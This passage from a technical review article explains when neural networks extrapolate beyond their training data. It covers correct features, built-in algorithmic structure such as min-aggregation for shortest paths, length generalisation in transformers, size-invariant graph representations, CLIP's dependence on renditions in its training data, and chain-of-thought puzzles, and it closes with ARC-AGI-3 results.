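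In the genetics task, networks had to recognise whether a stretch of 300 DNA bases codes for a protein. Coding DNA has a pattern that repeats every three bases, contains few stop signals in the reading frame and encodes a typical mix of amino acids. The researchers trained small transformers on yeast and tested them on five other organisms. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random coding stretch above a random non-coding one. Standard networks averaged 0.61 to 0.63 on the other organisms, where guessing gives 0.5, and a network with features for all three properties averaged 0.89. But these features also raised the AUC on yeast from 0.75–0.78 to 0.96, so much of the gain was unrelated to the change of organism.

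The tissue images give cleaner evidence, because performance in the training hospitals was nearly perfect whichever inputs the network used. Hospitals stain tissue differently, which changes its colours. A network trained to detect tumours in images from three hospitals had an AUC of 0.998 there and 0.754 at a new hospital. The researchers used a physical model of how dyes absorb light to convert every image to one standard stain, estimated from a single training image. This raised the AUC at the new hospital to 0.984. Rescaling each colour channel of each image to a standard mean and spread did as well, at 0.987, so the detailed physics was unnecessary. Applying the same random recolouring to every image lowered the AUC to 0.631, which shows that changing the colours is not enough unless it removes the differences between hospitals.

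### Why correct features are not enough

Aguilar and colleagues conclude that correct features are necessary but not sufficient. They are necessary only in a broad sense, because the right assumption can also come from the model class or from pretraining, as it did for TimesFM. To test whether correct features are sufficient, Aguilar and colleagues used artificial targets that are periodic in each of several inputs. They gave a network the exact sine and cosine of every input and tested it one period away from the training data.

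With four inputs that all interact and 81 training examples, the network did worse than always predicting the mean. It explained 66% of the variation with 256 examples and 99% with 625. These figures were almost the same inside the training range, so the failures came from an ordinary shortage of data. The features had reduced extrapolation to interpolation, but interpolating among many interacting inputs is itself hard. The network needed at least about four examples per input, multiplied across the inputs, which for eight inputs means $4^8 = 65{,}536$ examples.

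Nearly correct features can also fail outside the training range without any sign of failure inside it. The table shows root-mean-square errors for a target with two inputs.

| Features | Error in training range | Error one period away |
|---|---|---|
| Exact frequency | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Frequency 10% too low | 0.004 | 0.258 |
| Frequency 10% too high | 0.071 | 0.298 |
| Raw inputs | 0.012 | 0.554 |

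The training data covered exactly one period. Features with too low a frequency do not complete the circle within that range, so each training input maps to a different point on the circle and the network can fit any labels. Features with too high a frequency complete the circle before the range ends and map inputs with different labels to the same point, which raises the training error. A frequency that is too high is therefore much easier to rule out from the training data than one that is too low.

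Supplying the right features for only some of the inputs was worse than supplying none. For a target that multiplied four inputs together, the test error was 0.353 with raw inputs, 0.599 with exact features for two of the four, and 0.009 with exact features for all of them.

### Building a step of an algorithm into the network

A modeller can also build the difficult operation into the architecture and leave the inputs unchanged. A graph consists of points, called nodes, joined by edges. In a graph neural network, each node holds a list of numbers. In every round, a small inner network processes each neighbour's numbers together with the connecting edge, and the node combines the results, usually by adding them.

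Xu and colleagues explain why a different aggregation helps in finding shortest paths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm computes $d_k(u)$, the shortest distance from a starting node to node $u$ in at most $k$ steps, where $w(v,u)$ is the length of the edge from $v$ to $u$:

$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\,\big[\,d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\,\big].$$

A graph network that aggregates by taking the minimum has nearly the same form:

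$$h_k(u) = \min_{v}\, \mathrm{NN}_k\big(h_{k-1}(u),\, h_{k-1}(v),\, w(v,u)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{NN}_k$ is the inner network and $h_k(u)$ is the set of numbers at node $u$ after round $k$. If a node has neighbours at distances 3 and 5, with edges of length 4 and 1, its own distance is the smaller of 3 + 4 and 5 + 1, which is 6. The architecture computes the minimum, so the inner network only has to learn addition. Addition is linear, so a ReLU network can extrapolate it from suitably varied data. If the architecture summed over neighbours instead, the inner networks would have to compute the minimum themselves, and the minimum is not linear.

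In experiments, networks with the minimum built in extrapolated much better to graphs with new sizes, structures and edge lengths. Xu and colleagues proved a similar result for a simpler task, finding the largest number of edges at any node. In the NTK regime, a network that takes a maximum at the end learns this task exactly if the training graphs are varied enough, while one that only adds does not extrapolate well. Cycles alone would not be varied enough, because every node in a cycle has two edges.

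They also moved a nonlinear step into the inputs. To predict how an object moves under gravity, they took the mass of each other object, multiplied it by the displacement between the two, divided by the cube of their distance, and gave the network the result. The network could have calculated this from the masses and positions, but supplying it left only a linear calculation to learn and improved predictions for unseen masses and distances.

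Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, turn this explanation into a guarantee. Their simplest network has five parameters and performs one Bellman–Ford step. They train it on eight graphs, each a path of one or two edges. If its error at every node of these graphs is below $\varepsilon/20$, its error on any other graph is at most $\varepsilon$ times the correct answer, plus $\varepsilon$. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, training errors below 0.005 guarantee an error of at most 5.1 when the correct distance is 50.

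Low training error is enough here because a network this small, with a built-in minimum, cannot represent a function that fits the eight graphs but fails on others. For larger networks, Nerem and colleagues add a penalty on the number of nonzero parameters, which leaves no spare units whose output could change on other graphs. In practice they penalised the parameters' absolute values, which gradient descent can handle. The test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. When they ran a trained two-step network three times in a row on graphs of 1,000 nodes, the error was 0.004 with the penalty and 0.095 without it.

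### Periodic activation functions

Sine and cosine features are harder to choose when a target repeats with an unknown period. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, put the repetition into the activation function instead. Their "Snake" function, $x + \sin^2(ax)/a$, rises with ripples whose frequency depends on $a$. They prove that a wide enough network of such units can approximate any well-behaved periodic function on the entire number line, but not that training will find the parameters to do so.

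Snake networks continued a sine wave and the yearly temperature cycle of a Pacific island with the right period. Their tendency to find cycles is a poor guide when the cycles are irregular, and a test on the US stock market was less convincing. Ziyin and colleagues trained networks on daily values of a market index from 1995 to January 2020. Over the next four months, the Snake network had a mean squared error of 0.0089, compared with 0.0113 for a ReLU network. But it forecast a recession lasting until early 2022, whereas the US recession ended in April 2020 and share prices reached new highs that year.

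In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) found that Snake networks consistently failed to extrapolate even truly periodic signals, whether or not training could adjust the frequency. In one test, a single Snake unit had to learn a signal produced by an identical unit with $a = 1$. Training started from values of $a$ between 0.7 and 1.3 but usually stopped at a nearby local optimum rather than reaching 1. On a larger set of signals, Snake networks had a mean squared error of 0.375, compared with 0.071 for a standard recurrent network, which predicts each value from the preceding ones.

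The best methods, with errors of about 0.05, trained many small networks with different guesses of the period. Each network received the position within its guessed period, which is again a change of coordinates. The methods kept the guesses with the lowest error on held-out data from the training range. This worked because the training range covered ten periods, centred on zero. A guess 10% too long would be off by almost half a period at either end, so the held-out data could reveal it. With only one period of data, as in the table above, a similar error was undetectable. It also helped that the range of guesses included the true period.

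### Physical equations in the training loss

Physics-informed neural networks use a known differential equation to describe how a quantity, such as temperature, changes over space and time. The network takes a position and a time as inputs and predicts the quantity's value. Its training loss penalises errors in the starting and boundary values, and the residual, which is the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation at sampled points.

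Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained such networks on times from 0 to 0.5 and tested them up to time 1. The predictions remained almost perfect for a diffusion-reaction equation and good for diffusion alone. They were much worse for the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, and the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes the separation of two phases. In all four cases, the error grew exponentially after time 0.5. Once a network fitted the training range, adding layers, units, sample points or training time did not improve its extrapolation.

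Networks extrapolated poorly when the relative strengths of the waves in a solution changed over time, as in the Burgers and Allen–Cahn equations. High-frequency waves did not cause the failure. Large enough networks extrapolated well when a solution contained many waves that all shrank at the same rate. Training first on a wider family of equations reduced the extrapolation error by up to 82%, even when that training did not include later times.

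Including the correct equation was not enough because it was used only in the training loss, and only at times up to 0.5. This fits a general rule from Rocha and colleagues that an output has the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. A physics-informed network computes its output with an ordinary network at every time, while the graph network takes an exact minimum whenever it runs.

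### How much the modeller must know

Rocha and colleagues argue that built-in structure works only where a person has chosen the right one, so the designer has done the extrapolating. This is largely true of the shortest-path network. Anyone who knows enough to build the minimum operation into the network and choose the training graphs could run the Bellman–Ford algorithm directly. Nerem and colleagues think such a network could be part of larger systems that must learn other steps from data.

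Other assumptions leave more for the data to determine. Taking logarithms in the exoplanet test meant assuming a power law, but the exponents came from the data. The modeller did not need to know exactly which variables matter, because adding the star's radius and temperature raised linear regression's error only from 3.8% to 4.4%. For the tissue images, it was enough to assume that an image's overall colour does not indicate a tumour.

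The choice of model determines whether a set of features can be tested with the training data. The table compares linear regression with a neural network on four sets of inputs for the exoplanets.

| Inputs | Regression: training range | Regression: beyond | Network: training range | Network: beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log a$, $\log M$ | 4.2% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| $\log a$, $M$ | 7.6% | 14.1% | 4.7% | 58.2% |
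| $\log a$ | 16.4% | 21.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| $a$, $M$ | 26.0% | 63.1% | 6.9% | 79.0% |

For linear regression, the error in the training range ranks the inputs correctly, and this holds for all nine sets that Aguilar and colleagues tried. A straight line cannot curve to compensate for a wrong input, but a network can, so it can fit the training range almost as well with $M$ as with $\log M$. Comparing features with a rigid model first is therefore a useful check, although it can still miss a competing feature that also gives a nearly straight line within the training range.

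No such check was available for the tissue images, because the task needed a flexible network. The network's AUC in the training hospitals was slightly higher with raw images (0.998) than with the standard stain (0.996), so choosing between them by that AUC would have favored raw images. Aguilar and colleagues also propose fitting a short formula in each set of coordinates and comparing the errors outside the training range, but this requires labels from outside that range.

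If the equation is known, one can check the network without such labels by inserting its predictions for later times into the equation and measuring the residual. In the tests by Fesser and colleagues, both the residual and the error grew exponentially beyond the training range. A large residual shows that the predictions solve the assumed equation poorly, but a small one does not show that the equation is right.

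## Inputs longer or larger than any in training

Input length provides a clean test of extrapolation from a single environment. Researchers train a network on sequences up to one length and test it on longer ones, which have probability zero in training. They can compute the correct answer for both, and the labels need not contain noise.

Even complete, error-free training data can fit more than one rule. Suppose a network learns addition from numbers of at most 10 digits and then has to add 20-digit numbers. It could learn to carry a 1 across as many places as necessary, or to drop the 1 after carrying it ten places. Both rules give the right answer to every sum in the training range, so no training example can distinguish them. They also agree on almost all 20-digit sums, because fewer than one random pair in a billion has a carry that travels more than ten places. A test on random numbers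 could therefore miss the error.

Real networks often fail much sooner. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) describe a 2021 study by Nogueira and colleagues. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could extrapolate to 60 digits, and past a certain point more training examples made little difference.

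### What changes in a transformer

Most of these tests use transformers, which split an input into tokens, such as digits or pieces of words. In each layer, attention heads pass information to each token from the tokens before it. A head gives each earlier token $j$ a score $a_j$ and averages the information from these tokens using the weights $e^{a_j}/\sum_k e^{a_k}$.

The attention weights add up to one, so a longer input spreads them over more tokens. If the one relevant token has a score of 5 and all others have a score of 0, its weight is 75% among 50 tokens but only 3% among 5,000. One remedy is to multiply the scores by the logarithm of the input's length $n$. Before normalization, a token with score $s$ then contributes $n^s$, while the others, with scores of 0, contribute about $n$ in total. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*,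 apply this scaling to nearby tokens and distinguish three cases. As the input grows, a token's influence fades if $s$ is below 1, keeps a constant share if $s$ equals 1, and dominates if $s$ is above 1.

Longer inputs also contain new positions. A positional encoding gives the network each token's position. Learned absolute encodings store a separate vector for every position, so if training never goes past position 50, the vector for position 51 keeps its random starting values. Rotary encoding makes the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) prove in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* that, with rotary encoding, a rule such as "attend to the token three places back" works the same way at every length.

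This only helps if the task uses distances that occurred in training. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) gives a condition for exact transfer in a single head: the required distance settles on one value for nearly all late positions. Looking up the previous token meets this condition, but looking up the middle token does not, because its distance grows with the input.

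Rotary encoding can also fail in larger models. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) compares encodings in models with 345 million parameters and a training length of about 8,000 tokens. With rotary encoding, the models failed at 16,000 tokens, the first longer length tested. With no encoding, they were much worse by 32,000. The encoding used in T5, an older model, treats all large distances alike. With it, the models could still find a single hidden item among 512,000 tokens, but they got worse at harder retrieval tasks.

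### The same encodings in three architectures

Aguilar and colleagues tested whether the positional encoding matters in the same way outside transformers. They used a transformer and two state-space models, Mamba and S4D, which process a sequence in order and keep a running summary of it. State-space models don't normally need a positional encoding, but the researchers added the same encodings to all three models.

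The task was to label each position in a sequence. The labels were drawn at random from 256 possibilities and repeated every $P$ positions. The tokens were also random, so only the position predicted the label. Training covered four periods, and the test covered two more. The table shows the test error for $P = 256$, averaged over three random seeds. Random guessing gives an error of 99.6%.

| Encoding | Transformer | Mamba | S4D |
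|---|---|---|---|
| Sine and cosine with period $P$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard sines and cosines | 99.1% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| Learned absolute | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.7% |

None of the nine combinations made errors on the training lengths. As with the sine and cosine features for $\sin x$, the exact encoding gives each test position the same coordinates as a training position, but the researchers had to know the period to choose it. Four noise-free periods provide ample evidence of repetition, but a network can also fit them by memorising a label for each position. Training did not reliably find the right frequency even when the encoding made it learnable. The failure therefore came from which solution training selected, and better use of the same data could in principle have avoided it.

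### The short-program conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a general rule for when transformers extrapolate in length. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to succeed under three conditions:

- One transformer, with fixed parameters, can solve the task at every length.
- The solution is a short program in RASP-L, a small programming language modelled on the transformer.
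- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one layer. The language has no loops, and the only arithmetic it allows on positions is comparing them or moving to a neighbouring one. The conjecture is a version of the preference for simplicity that Goldblum and colleagues describe. It also specifies the language used to measure simplicity, which a general appeal to short descriptions leaves open.

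A short program can count from one number to another: it finds the two endpoints in the prompt, looks at the last number written, stops if that is the upper endpoint, and otherwise writes the next number. Transformers trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on counts of 100. Transformers trained only on sequences of the same length did not extrapolate at all, presumably because stopping after a fixed number of steps also fitted the data.

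This test was easier than it may seem. Zhou and colleagues packed several examples into each training input and shifted their positions, so training covered every position used in the test. The individual numbers had also appeared in training, and only the length of the count was new.

Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, has no known short program of this kind. The obvious method updates a running answer once per symbol, so longer strings need more steps, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In the experiments, accuracy was no better than chance once the test strings were five or more tokens longer than the training strings. Writing down the running answer after each 1 helped, because the network then had to do only one update at a time. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) instead repeats the same layers more times for longer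 inputs.

### Addition with two number formats

The network did as badly on ordinary addition as on parity, so Zhou and colleagues changed how they wrote the numbers. They put a matching label before digits in the same place, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7. The network could then find the digits it needed by their labels instead of calculating their positions. In one version, the network also wrote the answer backwards, as b1a9, so it could work out each carry from the previous digit of the answer. In the usual order, it has to write the first digit before it has worked out any carries.

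The researchers trained 20 networks for each maximum training length and tested them on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. With reversed answers, most networks were perfect once the training length exceeded 40 digits, although some runs still failed. With answers in the usual order, no network extrapolated at any training length.

Networks using either format extrapolated to random sums, where long carries are rare. Those that wrote answers in the usual order had therefore learned a rule that handled only short carries, much like the second rule in the 10-digit example. When the researchers trained these networks on carries of all lengths equally often, they extrapolated to the hard sums too. More varied training data could therefore make the right rule easier to learn, as the other format had.

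### From a conjecture to a theorem

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Huang, Yang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each $n$, the learner chooses among transformers that can read $n$ tokens and match the target on every input up to length $n/2$. It selects one that is almost as simple as possible, by a measure that counts layers and penalises large weights and attention between distant positions. If a single algorithm computes the target at every length and uses positions only in a periodic or local way, then for all large enough $n$ the selected transformer is correct on every input up to length $n$.

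The proof works by elimination. The limit on complexity leaves finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes its first error at some finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these errors, only correct algorithms remain. But the theorem doesn't give that length, and it applies to this learner, not to gradient descent.

Huang and colleagues show that the theorem covers tasks that a program in C-RASP can solve. C-RASP is a language for counting the earlier positions that have a given property and comparing the counts. For example, a program can check whether brackets balance by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end.

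Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with experiments. They trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested up to size 256. For each task, they trained 135 networks, covering three model sizes, nine positional encodings and five seeds. They counted a task as solved if even one network stayed above 90% accuracy, after a correction for guessing, at every test size, but no network did so on binary addition.

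C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of the 16 outcomes, more than any other theory. But networks failed to extrapolate on ten of the 16 tasks, so always predicting failure would have been right ten times. One of C-RASP's errors was on the task of finding the previous occurrence of a token and returning the token after it. C-RASP cannot express this efficiently because it has no way to look up a token by its content, but some networks learned the task and extrapolated. RASP-L allows such lookups, so the original conjecture does better than its formal version on this task.

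### How long the training inputs must be

Izzo and colleagues gave the first quantitative bounds for transformers. They show that for any two transformers and any long input, there is a short input on which each transformer behaves almost as it does on the long one. Two transformers that agree on all short inputs must therefore nearly agree on long ones. For instance, if the output depends only on the share of 1s, a string of a million symbols with 60% 1s has the same output as a string of ten symbols with six 1s.

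For one-layer transformers that compute with $p$ bits of precision, a sufficient training length is of the order of $2^{p/\gamma}$ or

$$|\Sigma|^6\,\Delta^7\left(\frac{L\tau}{\varepsilon}\right)^2,$$

whichever is larger. Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one, $L$ measures the size of the weights, $\Delta$ is the period of the positional encoding, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of distinct tokens, $\tau$ is the reach of local attention and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. When the second expression is the larger one, halving the allowed error requires four times the length. In experiments with small transformers, the error levelled off as test inputs became longer, and it levelled off lower after training on longer inputs.

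Yang and colleagues prove that no general formula of this kind can exist for C-RASP, even for programs with only two levels of counting. Their proof uses equations in whole numbers. A program can accept a string only if the string's symbol counts solve a given equation. Take $x^2 - 61y^2 = 1$, whose smallest solution in positive whole numbers has $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$. On all strings with fewer than a billion symbols, a program that checks for such a solution behaves exactly like one that rejects everything. If a formula gave a sufficient length for every program, one could decide whether any equation has a solution by checking all strings up to that length. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this. (The two-layer bound of Izzo and colleagues is compatible with this result, because it covers a more restricted class of transformers and allows a small error.)

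Real computers round their numbers, and for transformers with fixed precision there is a bound on how long training strings need to be for the model to generalize to longer inputs. Yang and colleagues prove that this bound grows exponentially with the size of the program, and that in the worst case at least one training string has to be that long.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) also considers the number of training examples. One of its tasks is to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared in a string. The answer is always no for a string of 14 letters, so a model can't learn the rule from such strings, however many it sees. A random string needs about 50 letters on average to contain all 15.

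More generally, let $C$ be a length at which any difference between the network and the target must be able to show. With $N$ random strings of up to $K$ symbols from an alphabet of size $s$, the error on longer strings is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N \cdot \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C]},$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s)$ is the number of successes in $K$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$. Take $s = 2$ and $C = 10$. At $K = 10$ the probability is 1 in 1,024, and at $K = 20$ it is 0.59. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Beyond that, extra length helps little, because the probability cannot exceed 1.

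Henry and colleagues found the same trade-off in trained transformers, using ten seeds and test strings five times as long as the training strings. They kept only networks that had fitted the training data perfectly. The constants in the bounds are too large to give useful numbers for real models, and the bounds were derived for transformers without positional encodings.

### When more training makes extrapolation worse

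The bounds describe what the data can determine, but training details also affect the result. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained transformers with 400 million parameters on inputs of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on 4,000 to 8,000. As training continued, performance on the longer inputs rose, then declined. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the decline began after 12,000 to 28,000 steps. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps, with a score 55% higher, and later fell to almost half that peak.

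Dropout, which randomly sets some values inside the network to zero during training, greatly reduced the decline when the researchers applied it in the right place. A modified model with 3 billion parameters found a hidden item with perfect accuracy in inputs 64 times as long as its training inputs. Mamba2, a state-space model, also benefited.

Vasylenko and colleagues note that developers of language models mostly avoid the problem by continuing training on longer texts. This only moves the boundary outwards, as does the strip of data past the edge of the training window.

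### Graphs of a new size

Graphs raise the same problem, because their number of nodes can change. *Size-Invariant Graph Representations for Graph Classification Extrapolations* (Bevilacqua, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2021) addresses it with a causal model in which a single training size can be enough. Each node has a hidden random type, and a hidden function $W$, called a graphon, gives the probability of an edge between any two types. $W$ also determines the label, apart from noise. The environment determines the number of nodes but does not affect the label.

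In the simplest test, $W$ is a constant $p$, and the network must tell whether $p$ is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. A graph with 80 nodes has about 630 edges if $p = 0.2$ and 1,580 if $p = 0.5$. A graph with 140 nodes and $p = 0.2$ has about 1,950. A network that learned to classify the 80-node graphs by counting edges would therefore assign too high a $p$ to the larger graph. When $p = 0.2$, the share of node pairs joined by an edge is close to 0.2 at both sizes.

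Bevilacqua and colleagues use such shares for all connected patterns of up to $k$ nodes, for example triangles. Let $\Gamma$ be the list of these shares and $|\mathcal{F}_{\le k}|$ the number of patterns. For a training graph with $N^{\text{tr}}$ nodes and a test graph with $N^{\text{te}}$ nodes from the same $W$, they prove that

$$\Pr\big[\|\Gamma^{\text{tr}} - \Gamma^{\text{te}}\|_\infty > \varepsilon\big] \le 2|\mathcal{F}_{\le k}|\left(e^{-\varepsilon^2 N^{\text{tr}}/8k^2} + e^{-\varepsilon^2 N^{\text{te}}/8k^2}\right).$$

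The left side is the probability that any share differs by more than $\varepsilon$. The bound is loose. Even for patterns of at most two nodes, it guarantees a difference below 0.1 with 95% probability only when each graph has at least about 16,000 nodes. In the simple test, the share of edges varies far less than the bound allows, with a standard deviation of about 0.007 at 80 nodes and $p = 0.2$.

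The researchers compared a classifier that uses these shares with three standard graph networks. They trained the models on random graphs with 80 nodes and tested them on graphs with 140. They also trained the models to recognise schizophrenia from brain-scan graphs with 264 nodes, then made the healthy people's test graphs about 40% smaller. The table shows test accuracy with standard deviations.

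| Method | Random graphs | Brain graphs |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 88% ± 10 | 55% ± 9 |
| PNA | 65% ± 12 | 61% ± 8 |
| GIN | 64% ± 12 | 36% ± 9 |
| Pattern shares | 100% ± 0 | 72% ± 4 |

On new graphs the same size as the training graphs, all four methods scored 100% on the random graphs and between 72% and 76% on the brain graphs. When a version of the random-graph test used two training sizes, invariant risk minimisation raised the standard networks' accuracy by only about one point.

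The causal assumptions exclude many real tasks. Whether a network has more than a thousand triangles depends on its size, so the label is not a function of $W$ alone. The assumptions also exclude road networks. A junction has three or four roads however large the map is, so the share of pairs of junctions joined directly by a road falls as the map grows.

Recent tests also show that the outcome depends on which quantities change with size. *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) reports on models trained to predict processes on graphs of 64 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 8,192. Errors grew with graph size, and grew more when a few nodes had far more connections than the rest. In *GraphUniverse* (2025), networks trained to find communities in graphs of 50 to 200 nodes lost only about 2% in accuracy on graphs of up to 700 nodes. This task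 mainly requires looking at each node's neighbours. GIN learned to count all the triangles in small graphs but failed on larger ones, where the total lies outside the training range.

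## Large pretrained models and the breadth of their training data

In the length and graph tests, researchers knew exactly what the training data contained. The largest image and language models learn from data collected across much of the web, and their developers mostly don't publish its contents. When such a model answers a query that looks new, it may have extrapolated, or its training data may have covered similar queries.

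A web-scale collection pools many environments, such as news photographs, children's drawings and museum catalogues, mostly with no record of which environment each example came from. Formally, the collection still comes from one distribution, since each example is a random draw from everything the collector could reach.

If one web picture in ten million shows a camel on grass, a collection of one million pictures has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a collection of 400 million should contain about 40. Both collections come from the same distribution, but only a model trained on the smaller one would have to extrapolate to recognise a camel on grass.

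Broad training data don't determine how a model should handle queries they don't cover, and data pooled without environment labels generally can't identify the reliable features. However, some web captions can partly replace those labels. For example, "sketch of a camel" gives the style as well as the animal. Whether a large model has extrapolated therefore depends on what its training data contained. Removing a known kind of data and training again is one way to find out how much the contents matter.

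### Removing drawings from an image collection

CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions, classifies a picture by comparing it with category names. It recognises sketches and paintings much better than older classifiers trained on ImageNet's photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tests whether CLIP extrapolated from photographs to drawings or was simply trained on many drawings.

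They started with about 200 million web images and labelled 19,000 of them by hand as photographs, renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art and other images with simplified textures) or ambiguous. They used these labels to train and check classifiers, which then sorted the whole collection. They accepted an image only when the classifier's confidence reached a level at which it was right 98% of the time on held-out examples. This gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the standard test sets, some of which mixed photographs and renditions.

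They then trained CLIP from scratch on several collections of 57 million images. The table shows its average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. Besides renditions, the random sample contained ambiguous images, which could also have helped. The third row shows that the missing renditions caused the loss, because replacing 13 million photographs with renditions was enough to restore the accuracy.

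On most rendition tests, the model trained on photographs was about 40% as accurate as one trained on an equally large random sample, and this ratio hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger collections too, which is plausible but beyond the range they tested.

In an earlier study, Mayilvahanan and others removed the training images that most resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. The 2024 study found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. So CLIP can recognise a drawing without having trained on a near copy of it, provided that it has trained on other drawings.

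Photographs also helped somewhat. The 17.8% accuracy is well above chance, and models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But some of the 17.8% may come from drawings left among the photographs. If 2% of the 57 million "photographs" were something else, that would be over a million images.

### Letter puzzles with a known training set

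The same question arises when language models solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied this question by training small language models from scratch on artificial puzzles, so that they knew every kind of problem in the training data.

Each puzzle applies two operations to a string of letters. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model has to write the string after the first operation and then the final answer. On the combinations of operations used in training, the models got both strings right every time. The table shows the results on combinations missing from training.

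| Trained on | Tested on | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs except shift–shift | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| All pairs except rotate–rotate | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the correct chain for APPLE is NCCYR and then APPLE again, because two rotations by 13 places cancel out. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models instead followed the most similar pair of operations in their training data, rotating correctly and then shifting, which gave CCYRN. In the last two rows, the models applied the operations in the order used in training. The intermediate string was wrong, but the final answer was right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

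The first two rows have the same form as the two-by-two tables of animals and backgrounds, with three cells filled and one empty. When rotate–rotate is missing from the training data, a shift follows every initial rotation. The rule "after a rotation, shift" therefore fits the data as well as the rule "carry out the second operation named in the puzzle". Assuming that the two steps are independent would favor the second rule, much as assuming additivity fills the fourth cell of a table, but the training data did not require the models to assume independence.

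When Zhao and colleagues continued the training with about 0.015% of the unseen data from the missing cell included, the models quickly learned the new combinations. For four-letter strings, of which there are 456,976, this would be about 69 examples, too few for the models to have memorised the answers for all the others. The models must already have been able to carry out each operation and mainly needed to learn that the second step could vary.

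Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning in steps works on or near the training distribution and becomes fragile even under moderate changes. They support this with a theorem that bounds the test error by

$$\text{training error} + 2B\Delta + \text{a sampling term},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\Delta$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For a combination that never occurs in training, $\Delta$ is 1. The bound is then at least $2B$, although the loss cannot exceed $B$, so the theorem gives no information about such combinations. In particular, it doesn't predict failure. The shortest-path networks of Nerem and colleagues also faced a $\Delta$ of 1 when tested on larger graphs, and they succeeded because of their architecture.

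The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The pattern was similar in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and it also appeared in two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, after further training on the puzzles. Broad pretraining did not supply the missing assumption in these two models, although they may have learned the narrow rule from the further training, which covered only a few combinations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles lack the variety of natural language and that nobody outside the companies that train commercial models can measure how far a query lies from those models' training data.

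### New games with unknown rules

The strongest evidence that large models can deal with unfamiliar problems comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and accepts a few kinds of action (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It gives no instructions, so the player must discover by trial what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The Foundation scores models on private games, which it designed to have little in common with the 25 public ones. It included a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed it.

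The score depends on how few actions a model needs. For each level, it is the square of the ratio of a good human player's number of actions to the model's, up to a cap. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human player gets 1% for the level, and one that needs about 19% more gets 70%.

When the games came out, the best of the four leading models scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one (ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

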